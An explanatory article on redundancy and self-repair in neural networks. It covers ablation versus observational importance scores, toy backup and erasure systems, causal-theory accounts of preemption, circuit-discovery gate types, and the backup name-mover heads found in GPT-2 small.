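# Redundancy and backup components in neural networks: why a part that looks important can often be removed with little effect

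## How the importance of a model component is measured

A neural network is redundant when several of its parts can each support the same output, so that no single part is necessary. Researchers usually notice redundancy when a part contributes a good deal to the right answer in the intact network, yet deleting it hardly changes the answer. Sometimes the cause is a backup component, a part that contributes little in the intact network and more once another part is gone. Researchers have documented such cases in language models since 2022. Similarly, biologists have found that knocking out a gene can leave an organism looking unchanged because a second gene performs the same function.

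Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a numerical example. One component of a language model adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word. Deleting it should lower the score by 0.5, but the score falls by only 0.2 because later parts of the network change their own contributions and together add back 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair.

Deletion is the standard test of whether a network uses a given mechanism. *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes earlier work as measuring a component's importance by the damage that results from disabling it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of language models, raises the question of whether a model refuses a request because of an internal concept of toxicity or because of a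 surface cue, such as the mention of a demographic group. A researcher could test this by deleting the component that seems to carry the toxicity concept. If the model still refuses, the concept may nonetheless play a part, because a second component may be able to do the same work.

Based on their experiments, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Hydra Effect* against treating a weak deletion effect as proof that a component is unimportant. It is also easy to make the opposite mistake of treating a high score on some measure of importance as proof that a component matters. A component can score high without having influenced the output, and in that case the weak deletion effect is the accurate measurement.

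### How a transformer computes its output

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. A stack of layers then adds more vectors to the embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every token position has its own stream, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

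Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from the stream of one token to the stream of another. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a non-linear function. With z(l) for the stream after layer l, and a(l) and m(l) for the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP parts, the update is

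z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

The final residual stream is the embedding plus everything the components have added. A component here is any part that a researcher can remove separately: an attention head, an attention layer, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

The residual stream only adds vectors together, so a vector added by an early layer stays available to every later layer unless one of them adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and neurons do this. An early component can thus affect the output directly, if its vector stays in the stream until the end, or indirectly, if later components take that vector as input and change what they add.

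After the last layer, the network normalises the stream. One variant, RMSNorm, divides the vector by σ, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The more common LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. The unembedding matrix then produces one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

A single logit means little, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. McGrath and colleagues therefore subtract the average logit over the vocabulary. Another solution is to take the difference between two logits. The demonstration notebook of TransformerLens, a software library for studying the insides of language models, does this with GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. One of its prompts is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to",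 where the right continuation is Mary. Over eight prompts of this kind, the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one by 3.55 on average, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. When the notebook changes the prompts so that the other person is the giver, the same difference averages −3.55. A component that raises both names' logits equally, such as one that favours names over other words, does not affect the difference.

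### Scores from the intact run

An observational measure scores a component's importance from a run of the intact model. The simplest is activity, which is how strongly a neuron fires or how large a vector a head adds. Activity shows that the component responds to the input, but not whether that response has any later effect, since a large vector can point in a direction that no later layer or logit is sensitive to.

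A probe is a separate classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal activations to predict a property, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. High accuracy shows that the information is present and that a classifier can extract it, but does not show that the network uses it. Mueller and colleagues report that probes return many false positives, because activations can correlate with a concept without carrying the concept's influence to the output.

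The direct effect measures more closely how a component affects the answer. With σ fixed at its value in the intact run, everything between the final stream and the logits is linear, so the answer's logit is a sum of one term for each component (plus a constant in some models). A component's direct effect is its term in this sum, which is the dot product of its scaled output with the direction that the unembedding matrix assigns to the answer. For example, in a two-dimensional stream, a scaled output of (2, 1) and an answer direction of (0.5, −0.5) would give a direct effect of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. For a logit difference, the direction is the right name's direction minus the wrong name's.

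The direct effect excludes any influence a component has through other components. A head may supply an intermediate result that the whole answer depends on and still have a direct effect near zero. At earlier token positions, a component's direct effect on the prediction is exactly zero, because information from those positions can reach the last position only through an attention head.

Gradient attribution covers those longer routes too. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to an activation, that is, the rate at which the output would change under a tiny nudge. To estimate what would happen if an activation h took another value h′, a researcher multiplies the slope by the size of the change:

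estimated change in m = (∂m/∂h) × (h′ − h),

where m is the chosen output, such as a logit difference. With h′ = 0 the estimate is the gradient times the activation, with its sign reversed. One forward and one backward pass through the network yield the estimate for every component at once, which explains the method's popularity.

However, the slope is accurate only close to the intact run. If the output were the square of an activation of 3, the slope would be 6 and gradient times activation would be 18, but setting the activation to zero would reduce the output by only 9. A more serious problem for measuring redundancy is that the slope doesn't include the effect of later components that switch on only after a large change. Mueller and colleagues describe gradient attributions as local linear approximations that are "technically not causal". A gradient does describe the effect of a tiny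 hypothetical change, but it still belongs with the observational measures because computing it doesn't involve removing anything.

### Replacing a component's output

An ablation, sometimes called a knockout, replaces a component's output with another value and lets all later components recompute. The result depends on which value the experimenter chooses.

The obvious way to remove a component is to set its output to zero. If the output is never near zero in ordinary use, later layers then receive an input unlike anything from training, and this may cause some of the damage. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs keeps it in a more familiar range. Resampling replaces it with the output that the same component produced on some other input. Rushing and Nanda draw that other input from the general text on which language models train. McGrath and colleagues use 15 alternative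 prompts for each measurement and found that the effect varies substantially from one replacement to the next.

A more selective knockout replaces a component's value with the value it takes on an input that differs in a single respect. For subject-verb agreement, Mueller and colleagues give the pair "The key" and "The keys". Replacing a neuron's value on one with its value on the other disturbs only what depends on grammatical number. Replacing the value with zero or an average removes everything the component carried, relevant or not. This would pick out a neuron that detects the word "dog" if its loss happened to make the right verb less likely, even though such a neuron has no general role in agreement. Matched pairs can instead miss a component that the model needs for the task, because a component that gives the same output on both inputs will show no effect. A null result can therefore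 come from the choice of replacement rather than from redundancy.

The TransformerLens notebook runs the experiment in reverse. It starts from the prompt with the wrong giver, inserts one component's output from the original prompt, and records how much of the original logit difference returns, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is full recovery. This tests whether the component can restore the answer, whereas a knockout tests whether the model can still produce the answer without it. If two components can each supply what the model needs for the answer, neither is necessary, though inserting either one might be enough to restore it.

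### Total and direct effect in formulas

McGrath and colleagues state both quantities in the notation of causal inference. Let u be the prompt, Y the output of interest (say, the answer's logit), and Z the output of the component under study, with normal value z and replacement z′. The expression do(Z = z′) means that the experimenter forces Z to the value z′, whatever the earlier layers would have produced. The total effect is

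TE = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u | do(Z = z)).

In words: run the network on the prompt with the replacement in place, let everything after it react, and subtract the output of the ordinary run. This is the knockout effect. The direct effect is

DE = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u | do(Z = z)),

where M stands for all the other components and m(u) for their values in the ordinary run. The experimenter again inserts the replacement, but now freezes every other component at its normal output, so that only the component's own term in the logit can change.

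Both formulas measure the change when a component is removed, so they give negative values for a component that supports the answer. In the numerical case above, the component's contribution of 0.5 gives a DE of −0.5, and the TE is −0.2. The direct effect can still be called observational even though the second formula contains an intervention, because with the other components and σ frozen, the formula reduces to the dot product for z′ minus the one for z. When z′ is zero, the result is the negative of the z term, which a researcher can read off the intact run.

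Researchers use the term "indirect effect" in different ways. Mueller and colleagues use it for the effect of replacing a component, and use "total effect" for the effect of changing the entire input. McGrath and colleagues use "indirect effect" for the part of a component's influence that passes through later components.

### Ranking components

Researchers rank components by giving each one a score and sorting the list, usually to keep the top few as the explanation of a behaviour. The order depends on which score they use and how they treat its sign. The TransformerLens notebook sorts heads by absolute value, so a head that pushes strongly against the right answer ranks near the top.

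Ranking components by knockout takes a separate run for each one. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, few enough to test one at a time, but they form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. Researchers therefore mostly knock out one component at a time, or search sets with shortcuts that, as Mueller and colleagues point out, do not guarantee the best set. Two heads that can fully compensate for each other's removal will both rank near the bottom by single knockouts, even if removing both in the same run, called a joint knockout, would ruin the answer.

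### Why the knockout effect should be the larger one

Before making their measurements, McGrath and colleagues expected a knockout to cost at least as much as the direct effect. Removing a component takes its own term out of the logit. It also deprives later components of an input that they may need, and if they then perform worse, the loss grows. The additive structure makes the bookkeeping simple. With σ fixed,

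change in logit = change in the component's own term + sum of the changes in later components' terms.

If later components ignore the removed one, the sum is zero and the two effects are equal. If they depended on it and now contribute 0.4 less, a component with a direct effect of 0.5 costs 0.9. A fall of only 0.2 requires the sum to be +0.3. (When σ is free to move, normalisation rescales every term, and that alone can restore part of the loss.)

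The expectation is a reasonable default, but it isn't mathematically guaranteed. It assumes that later components build on what earlier ones supply. It fails if a later component was subtracting part of the removed contribution and stops once there is nothing to subtract, or if a later component begins to supply the answer itself. McGrath and colleagues found the reverse ordering in a language model, so it needs an explanation.

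When removing a component has little effect, the explanation depends on which observational score was high. If the component was strongly active or a probe on it was accurate, the network may never have used it. That explanation is less plausible for a component with a large direct effect, because its contribution is one of the terms that add up to the answer's logit. If removing that term barely changes the total, other terms must have changed.

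## Four small systems in which observation and knockout disagree

The four systems below are small enough to work out by hand. They show how the other terms can change and how a component can look important while contributing nothing. In each system, the output stands for the logit of the right answer, and component A normally has a value of 2.5. Removing a component means setting it to zero. The loss is how much the output then falls, so a negative loss means the output rose.

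### Backup, erasure, duplicates and an unused copy

In the backup system, a second component computes B = max(0, 2 − A), and the output is A + B. When A is 2.5, B is 0, so A's direct effect is the entire output, 2.5. A's gradient score (gradient times activation) is also 2.5, because a tiny change in A leaves B at 0 and changes the output by the same amount. But if a researcher sets A to 0, B rises to 2, and the output falls by only 0.5. Removing B alone leaves the output unchanged, while removing both components lowers it by 2.5.

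In the erasure system, the second component is C = −0.8A, and the output is A + C. Normally A is 2.5 and C is −2, so the output is 0.5. A's direct effect is again 2.5, because it is measured with C held fixed. The gradient includes the change in C. Raising A by 0.01 lowers C by 0.008, so the output rises by 0.002. The slope is therefore 0.2, and the gradient score is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. The knockout effect is also 0.5, because removing A reduces C to 0 and the output falls from 0.5 to 0. Removing C alone raises the output to 2.5.

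Both are milder versions of a toy model by McGrath and colleagues, in which the knockout has no effect. The toy model's output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. If f = −x, the output is 0 with or without x. If f is 0 while x is intact and becomes u when x changes, the output is u either way. In the versions here, the knockout still causes a loss of 0.5 because compensation in real networks is usually incomplete, as in Rushing and Nanda's example.

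The duplicates are two components, A = B = 2.5, with the output min(2.5, A + B). Their sum is 5, so a small change in either one leaves the sum above the ceiling of 2.5, and both gradients are zero. Removing one leaves the output at 2.5, while removing both brings it to 0. In a transformer, the ceiling would have to be in a later component that takes A and B as input, because the residual stream only adds.

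Finally, a component D can be an exact copy of A in a system whose output is A alone. D is as active as A, and a probe would be equally accurate on both. But nothing downstream takes D as input, so its gradient and knockout effect are zero.

| System | Component | Activity | Direct effect | Gradient × activation | Loss from removing it alone | Loss from removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
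| Backup | A | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Erasure | A | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| | C | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | | |
| Duplicates | A | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| | B | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Unused copy | A | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| | D | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |

The unused copy D has the same activity, direct effect, gradient score and single-knockout loss as either duplicate. Only the joint knockout distinguishes D from the duplicates here. Removing either duplicate alone causes no loss, but removing both causes a loss of 2.5. Removing D along with A causes no more loss than removing A alone.

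### Pairwise interaction

The last column of the table is the interaction between the two components:

interaction = loss from removing both − loss from removing the first − loss from removing the second.

The interaction is 2.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 2.0 for the backup system and 0.5 − 0.5 − (−2) = 2.0 for the erasure system, so a positive interaction does not prove that there is a backup.

Rearranging the formula gives the interaction as the loss from removing the second component when A is already gone, minus the loss from removing it while A is present. That is 2 − 0 for the backup B and 0 − (−2) for the eraser C. The two results agree because removing A raises the second component's contribution by 2 in both systems, and the interaction measures only this increase, not the contribution's starting value.

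Freezing the second component doesn't distinguish the two systems either. Removing A while holding B at 0 lowers the output from 2.5 to 0. In the other system, removing A while holding C at −2 lowers the output from 0.5 to −2. The loss is 2.5 in both. Self-repair is this frozen loss minus the ordinary loss of 0.5, so it is 2.0 in both.

The second component's own contribution distinguishes the two systems. B adds nothing in the intact run and adds 2 after A is removed, while C subtracts 2 in the intact run and contributes nothing after A is removed. Removing only the second component also distinguishes them, because the output doesn't change without B but rises without C. The joint knockout does too, because removing B along with A makes the damage worse than removing A alone, while removing C along with A doesn't.

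The gradient also happens to separate the two systems in the table, giving A scores of 2.5 and 0.5, but it is less reliable. Suppose the eraser contributed a flat −2 whenever A exceeded 1. Its slope at A = 2.5 would be zero, so A's gradient score would be 2.5, as in the backup system, even though knocking out A would still lower the output by only 0.5.

Removing components in pairs can also fail to show that they matter. With three duplicates under the same ceiling, removing any two would have no effect, and every pairwise interaction would be zero.

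### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers discussed cases like these long before anyone removed parts of a neural network. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the logic of knockouts to the counterfactual theory of causality, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. In that theory, an event E depends causally on C if E would happen with C and would not happen without it. A single knockout tests the second condition.

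The theory has trouble when an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks arrive together and the bottle breaks, the breaking depends on neither throw, because either rock alone would have broken it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the duplicates are an example. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, her throw preempts Billy's, which would otherwise have broken it. The backup system works the same way, since A's presence keeps B at zero. Mueller classes the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues observed as preemption.

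Mueller argues that single interventions produce an incomplete list of causes. Researchers remove one component at a time and keep those whose removal changes the output by more than some threshold, which excludes redundant causes. Even a few omissions matter, he argues, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the method would then systematically miss those kinds. The problem largely remains even though effects in a network come in degrees. Two neurons may feed a third whose response has levelled off. Removing either one then makes little difference, so a researcher who applies a threshold will discard both.

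The two neurons can do different jobs. In an example from Mueller, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a component that predicts country names. They may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but more varied inputs could reveal the difference.

Mueller thinks preemption is easier to uncover than overdetermination, because a researcher can remove the components already found and see whether others now affect the output. With overdetermination, there is no obvious place to start. He also writes that an ordinary knockout would discover the preempting component, but this holds only if the backup is incomplete. Knocking out A in the backup system has a visible effect because B restores only 2 of the lost 2.5. If B were max(0, 2.5 − A), removing A would not change the output, and a search by single knockouts would miss A too, although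 measuring its direct effect would still identify it.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Mueller thinks redundancy is common, partly because engineers can prune trained networks with little loss of performance. But pruning also removes unused parts such as D. He conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same output, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them measurably weakens that output.

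Erasure differs because there is no second cause ready to take over. Its closest counterpart in Mueller's discussion is a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Dependence therefore doesn't always carry through a chain. If C cancelled A completely, C would depend on A and the output would depend on C, but the output would be zero with or without A.

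### Which component is responsible

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output lies with the layer that produces it in the intact network or with the parts that take over after a knockout. They suggest that theories of actual causation might help, which deal with the causes of a particular event, such as one person's cancer, rather than general claims such as "smoking causes cancer".

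Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, defines a cause by three conditions. First, the candidate cause and the outcome must both have occurred. Second, it must be possible to prevent the outcome by changing the candidate while holding some set of other variables (possibly empty) at their actual values. Third, the candidate must contain nothing superfluous, so "throwing a rock and sneezing" is not the cause of a broken bottle.

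The second condition is a form of freezing. To show that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, Halpern imagines that she doesn't throw and holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The bottle then stays whole. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause.

In the backup system, suppose the outcome is an output of at least 2 and removal is the only permitted change. Removing A leaves the output at 2, so under the plain test the outcome does not depend on A. If B is frozen at its actual value of 0, however, removing A brings the output to 0, so under the definition A, which acted in the intact run, is a cause. B is not a cause, because it was already at 0 and removing it changes nothing, regardless of what else is held fixed.

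*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) defends Halpern's freezing, which can look like a trick to get the desired answer, as a way to isolate one causal path by holding fixed everything off that path. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) objects that the imagined situation breaks the model's own rules. The model makes Billy a perfect shot, yet the test needs him to throw and miss an intact bottle. Likewise, the backup network never leaves B at 0 when A is absent unless an experimenter forces it to. The broken rules matter little when identifying which path carried the answer in the intact run, but they make the frozen result a poor prediction of what the network would do without A.

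With duplicates, freezing other variables at their actual values doesn't make the output depend on either copy alone, because the other copy's actual value of 2.5 is enough to produce the output. Under Halpern's definition, the pair is therefore the cause and each copy is only part of it. He reaches the same conclusion about a forest fire when lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough to start it. Under earlier versions of the definition, the experimenter can also change the other variable, so the lightning and the match each count as a cause.

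The erasure system exposes a weakness in the definition. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives, as he would have if neither had acted. But if the poison is held fixed, survival depends on the antidote, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival. Halpern accepts that this is counterintuitive and responds by also considering which situations are normal. The same problem arises in the erasure system if the outcome is defined as the output not falling below zero. Removing A with C frozen gives an output of −2, so A counts as a cause, although it only offsets a suppression that it triggers.

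Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of responsibility. A cause's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. After an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before one voter's choice became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Each duplicate gets 1/2, because the outcome depends on it only once the other is removed. In the backup system, A gets 1, because B was already 0 in the actual run and holding it there is not a change, and B gets 0. These values depend on how detailed the model is. Suzy gets 1/2 if the model records only who threw, and 1 if it also records whose rock hit.

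### Necessity, sufficiency and OR gates

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use "noising" to mean a knockout with values from an altered prompt, and "denoising" to mean the reverse experiment. Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the answer, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. The same terms appear in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score other models' answers. The library uses noising by default.

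Restoring one component can be sufficient to recover an answer even when the intact circuit needs other components too. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to produce the answer. Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back because its restored value already includes the information the head copied.

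Restoring a component can nevertheless distinguish a duplicate from an unused copy without a joint knockout, which the single-component measures in the table could not do. On an altered prompt where every component is 0, inserting the normal value of either duplicate raises the output from 0 to 2.5, while inserting the normal value of the unused copy D leaves it at 0.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) build this asymmetry into a classification of circuits, the sets of components and connections that researchers claim produce a given behaviour. They distinguish three ways for several components to feed a later one. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. They illustrate the gates with a one-layer transformer that has two heads with constant outputs. Each head outputs 1, except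 in the ADDER gate, where one outputs 1.5. The OR gate computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where x is the sum of the heads' outputs. This equals min(1, x), so the OR gate is the duplicates system with a ceiling of 1.

| Gate | Output with both heads | With one head | With neither | Interaction | Does corrupting one head in a normal run change the output? | Does restoring one head in a corrupted run change it? |
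|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Yes | No |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Most methods for finding circuits work by corrupting parts of a normal run, and Chen and colleagues show how three of them handle an OR gate. ACDC goes through the connections one by one and permanently drops any whose removal makes little difference. It drops the first input it tries and must then keep the other, so which input ends up in the circuit depends on the search order. EdgePruning, which learns what to switch off, also keeps only one input, and which one depends on the random starting values. The gradient-based method EAP gives both inputs scores near zero and misses the gate. When the methods instead restore parts of a corrupted run, all three find both inputs of the OR gate but have the same problems with AND gates.

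Chen and colleagues therefore run each method in both directions and compare the two circuits. Connections found only by corrupting a normal run belong to AND gates, those found only by restoring a corrupted run belong to OR gates, and those found both ways belong to ADDER gates. To check the labels in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each receiving component. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. For ADDER connections, removing a second one added considerably to the damage. This is useful evidence because the labels came from single interventions.

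They then compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, on three tasks, including the name prompts described earlier. Deleting a circuit found by the combined method hurt the model more than deleting one found by corruption alone, which suggests that fewer alternative routes remained. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. On the name task, with 1,000 connections, two corruption-only circuits differed on average by about 90 more connections than two combined circuits did for EdgePruning, and by about 5 more for EAP. On the same task, the OR gates that ACDC recovered almost always joined components that earlier work had assigned the same function, as expected if the components are interchangeable.

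In isolation, the combined circuits reproduced the model's output no better than the corruption-only ones, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. The labels also depend on the two circuits having about the same number of connections. If one is much larger, ADDER connections are mislabeled. The results also don't show how common redundancy is, because ACDC yielded roughly equal numbers of the three connection types, while EAP and EdgePruning yielded far fewer OR connections.

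Researchers can miss a silent backup both when they corrupt components in a normal run and when they restore them in a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, because either component can produce the answer. They add that such heads fit poorly with the usual methods of finding circuits. In the backup system, corrupting B in the normal run does nothing because B is already at 0. Restoring B in a corrupted run inserts its normal value, which is also 0. Researchers can detect B only by removing A and letting B react.

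### Redundancy measured in bits

Information theory offers another description of the duplicates. The mutual information between a component and the output is the number of bits by which knowing the component's value reduces uncertainty about the output. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, use it to define two averages for a set of components. With I for mutual information, they are

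average redundancy = sum of I(component; output) ÷ I(all components; output),

average vulnerability = sum of I(component; output, given all the others) ÷ I(all components; output).

The first average is the number of components that can each supply a typical bit of information about the output alone, and the second is the number that are each necessary for that bit.

Suppose the output is the result of a fair coin toss and two components each hold a copy of it. Each carries 1 bit about the output, and together they still carry only 1 bit, so the average redundancy is (1 + 1) ÷ 1 = 2. Either copy can be removed without losing information, because the other already provides it, so the average vulnerability is 0. The opposite case is an output that is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1. Neither bit alone carries any information about the output, but together they determine it, so the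 redundancy is 0 and the vulnerability is 2.

Gutknecht and colleagues also define an index with the same form as the pairwise interaction. It is the total information minus the sum of the information lost by removing each component alone. The index is 1 for the two copies and −1 for the opposite case, matching the signs for the OR and AND gates. With only two components, a positive value means that redundancy outweighs synergy, which is information available only from the components together. The index is harder to interpret for larger sets. For example, suppose any two of three components reveal the output, but each one alone carries no information about it. Removing any one component then loses no information.

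These quantities describe what an observer could infer, which may differ from what the network computes. Suppose A is 0 or 2.5 with equal probability in both the duplicates system and the system with the unused copy. In both systems, the second component and the output always equal A, so the mutual-information figures are identical. Each component carries 1 bit about the output, and an observer who sees only one of them can still infer the output exactly. But knocking out A when it is 2.5 leaves the output unchanged in the duplicates system and lowers it by 2.5 in the system with the unused copy, because D holds the same value as A but no later component uses it.

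## Backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers can identify the backup component in a toy system from its formulas, but in a trained network they have to find it by experiment. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) were the first to do so in a language model, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They found it by accident while trying to explain how GPT-2 small completes name prompts like the one about John and Mary. They removed the three attention heads that seemed to supply the answer, but the model still preferred the right name by almost the same margin.

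### The indirect-object circuit

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to find it is to collect the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the repeated name by 3.56 on average, and was higher 99.3% of the time.

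Their circuit for this task has 26 attention heads. In the usual notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Layers and heads are both numbered from 0, so the last of the model's 12 layers is layer 11.

The process starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads reach the same result indirectly. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next position, "went", and the induction heads at the second "John" attend to "went" because the copied information matches "John".

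Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) then carry this information to the last word of the prompt, "to", where the model makes its prediction. Their output makes later heads attend less to "John". It includes both the name and its position, and inverting the position signal changed the logit difference more than twice as much as inverting the name signal.

The last step depends on three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0). From the final position, they give "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average, and they raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each one would output if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

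Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced each head's output with the output it gives when the sentence contains three unrelated names instead, and let the change reach the logits only along routes that avoid other attention heads. This measures the head's direct effect, plus any effect that passes through MLP layers. The three name movers had the largest positive effects. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, later reported a combined direct effect of 2.52 for the three heads, on prompts where the total logit difference was 2.57.

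Heads 10.7 and 11.10 had large effects in the opposite direction. These negative name movers also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit.

### Knocking out the name movers

Most classes of head in the circuit have several members that do similar work, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers by knocking out all three known ones at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names, calculated separately for each template. This average still includes the information that a name belongs in that position, but not which name.

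Since the three heads seemed to supply nearly the whole logit difference, it should have collapsed. It fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then measured the heads' direct effects again with the name movers removed. Several heads that had made small contributions before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers subtracted less, and one of them, head 10.7, now contributed slightly towards the right name. Wang and colleagues excluded heads that already had another role in the circuit, kept the eight others whose effect exceeded 2%, and called them backup name movers. They describe this selection as arbitrary and say the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

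The eight heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 closely resemble the name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 favours "John", the wrong answer. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" but writes in the negative direction.

The backup heads also vary in importance after the knockout. Wang and colleagues measured this in the isolated circuit, with all heads outside it knocked out. Without the name movers, the logit difference was 2.11. Removing six of the backups one after another lowered it to 0.81. Removing head 11.2 caused the largest single drop, 0.42, although the size of each drop may depend on the order of removal. The other two backups, 9.0 and 11.9, each changed the logit difference by only 0.04, even with the name movers and the negative heads gone.

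At most six of the eight backup heads can have changed their own output in response to the knockout. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the earliest name movers, and heads in a layer run in parallel. These two therefore receive their input before any name mover has written to the residual stream, and their output is the same with or without the name movers. If their measured effect grew, the cause must be later in the network, in either the MLP layers that process their output or the final normalisation.

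Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Rushing and Nanda found some evidence for a different explanation, that successive layers all refine the same prediction.

### The completeness test

If Wang and colleagues had not tried this knockout, they would have left the backups out of the circuit, and the usual check, called faithfulness, would not have revealed the omission. This check compares the average logit difference of the whole model with the average after everything outside the circuit is knocked out. For the 26-head circuit, the two averages differ by 0.46, or 13% of the whole model's 3.56. For a simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads, they differ by only 0.1, so the simpler circuit looks better if faithfulness is the only test.

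Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when both suffer the same damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the score

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. They illustrate the idea with a model that contains two identical sub-circuits joined by an OR gate. A researcher who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful circuit. But if K is the sub-circuit that the researcher found, removing K leaves the circuit empty, while the model still has the other sub-circuit and performs the task as before. The incompleteness score is then large.

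Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They removed random sets, whole classes such as all the name movers, and sets built one head at a time to make the score as large as possible. The 26-head circuit did well on the random sets and whole classes, but the simpler circuit did badly on both, because the model kept much more of its logit difference after the removals than the circuit did. These tests revealed the missing heads, which the faithfulness test had not.

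Both circuits did poorly on the sets built to maximise incompleteness. For the 26-head circuit, incompleteness reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of these sets combined two name movers with two induction heads and a previous-token head, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why such mixtures had this effect. The circuit therefore fails the test they designed for it, and heads outside it probably contribute to the task when enough of the circuit is missing.

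Gong and colleagues later used a narrower version of the test, in which K is always the three name movers. They removed the name movers from the model and from the circuit, and measured how much the logit difference fell in each case. For a circuit without backups, the two drops differed by 0.47. Including the eight backups reduced this gap to 0.30, so they account for only about a third of it. Eight heads chosen by an automatic search reduced the gap somewhat further.

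### Measuring the hand-off

To see where the compensation comes from, Gong and colleagues repeated the knockout on prompts from a single template, using zero as the replacement value. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. This is a loss of 11%, compared with 5% in the original experiment, but the prompts and the replacement value were different. They also added up the direct contributions of each group of heads before and after the knockout:

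| Source of the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Remainder (MLP layers, embedding, constants) | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.29 |

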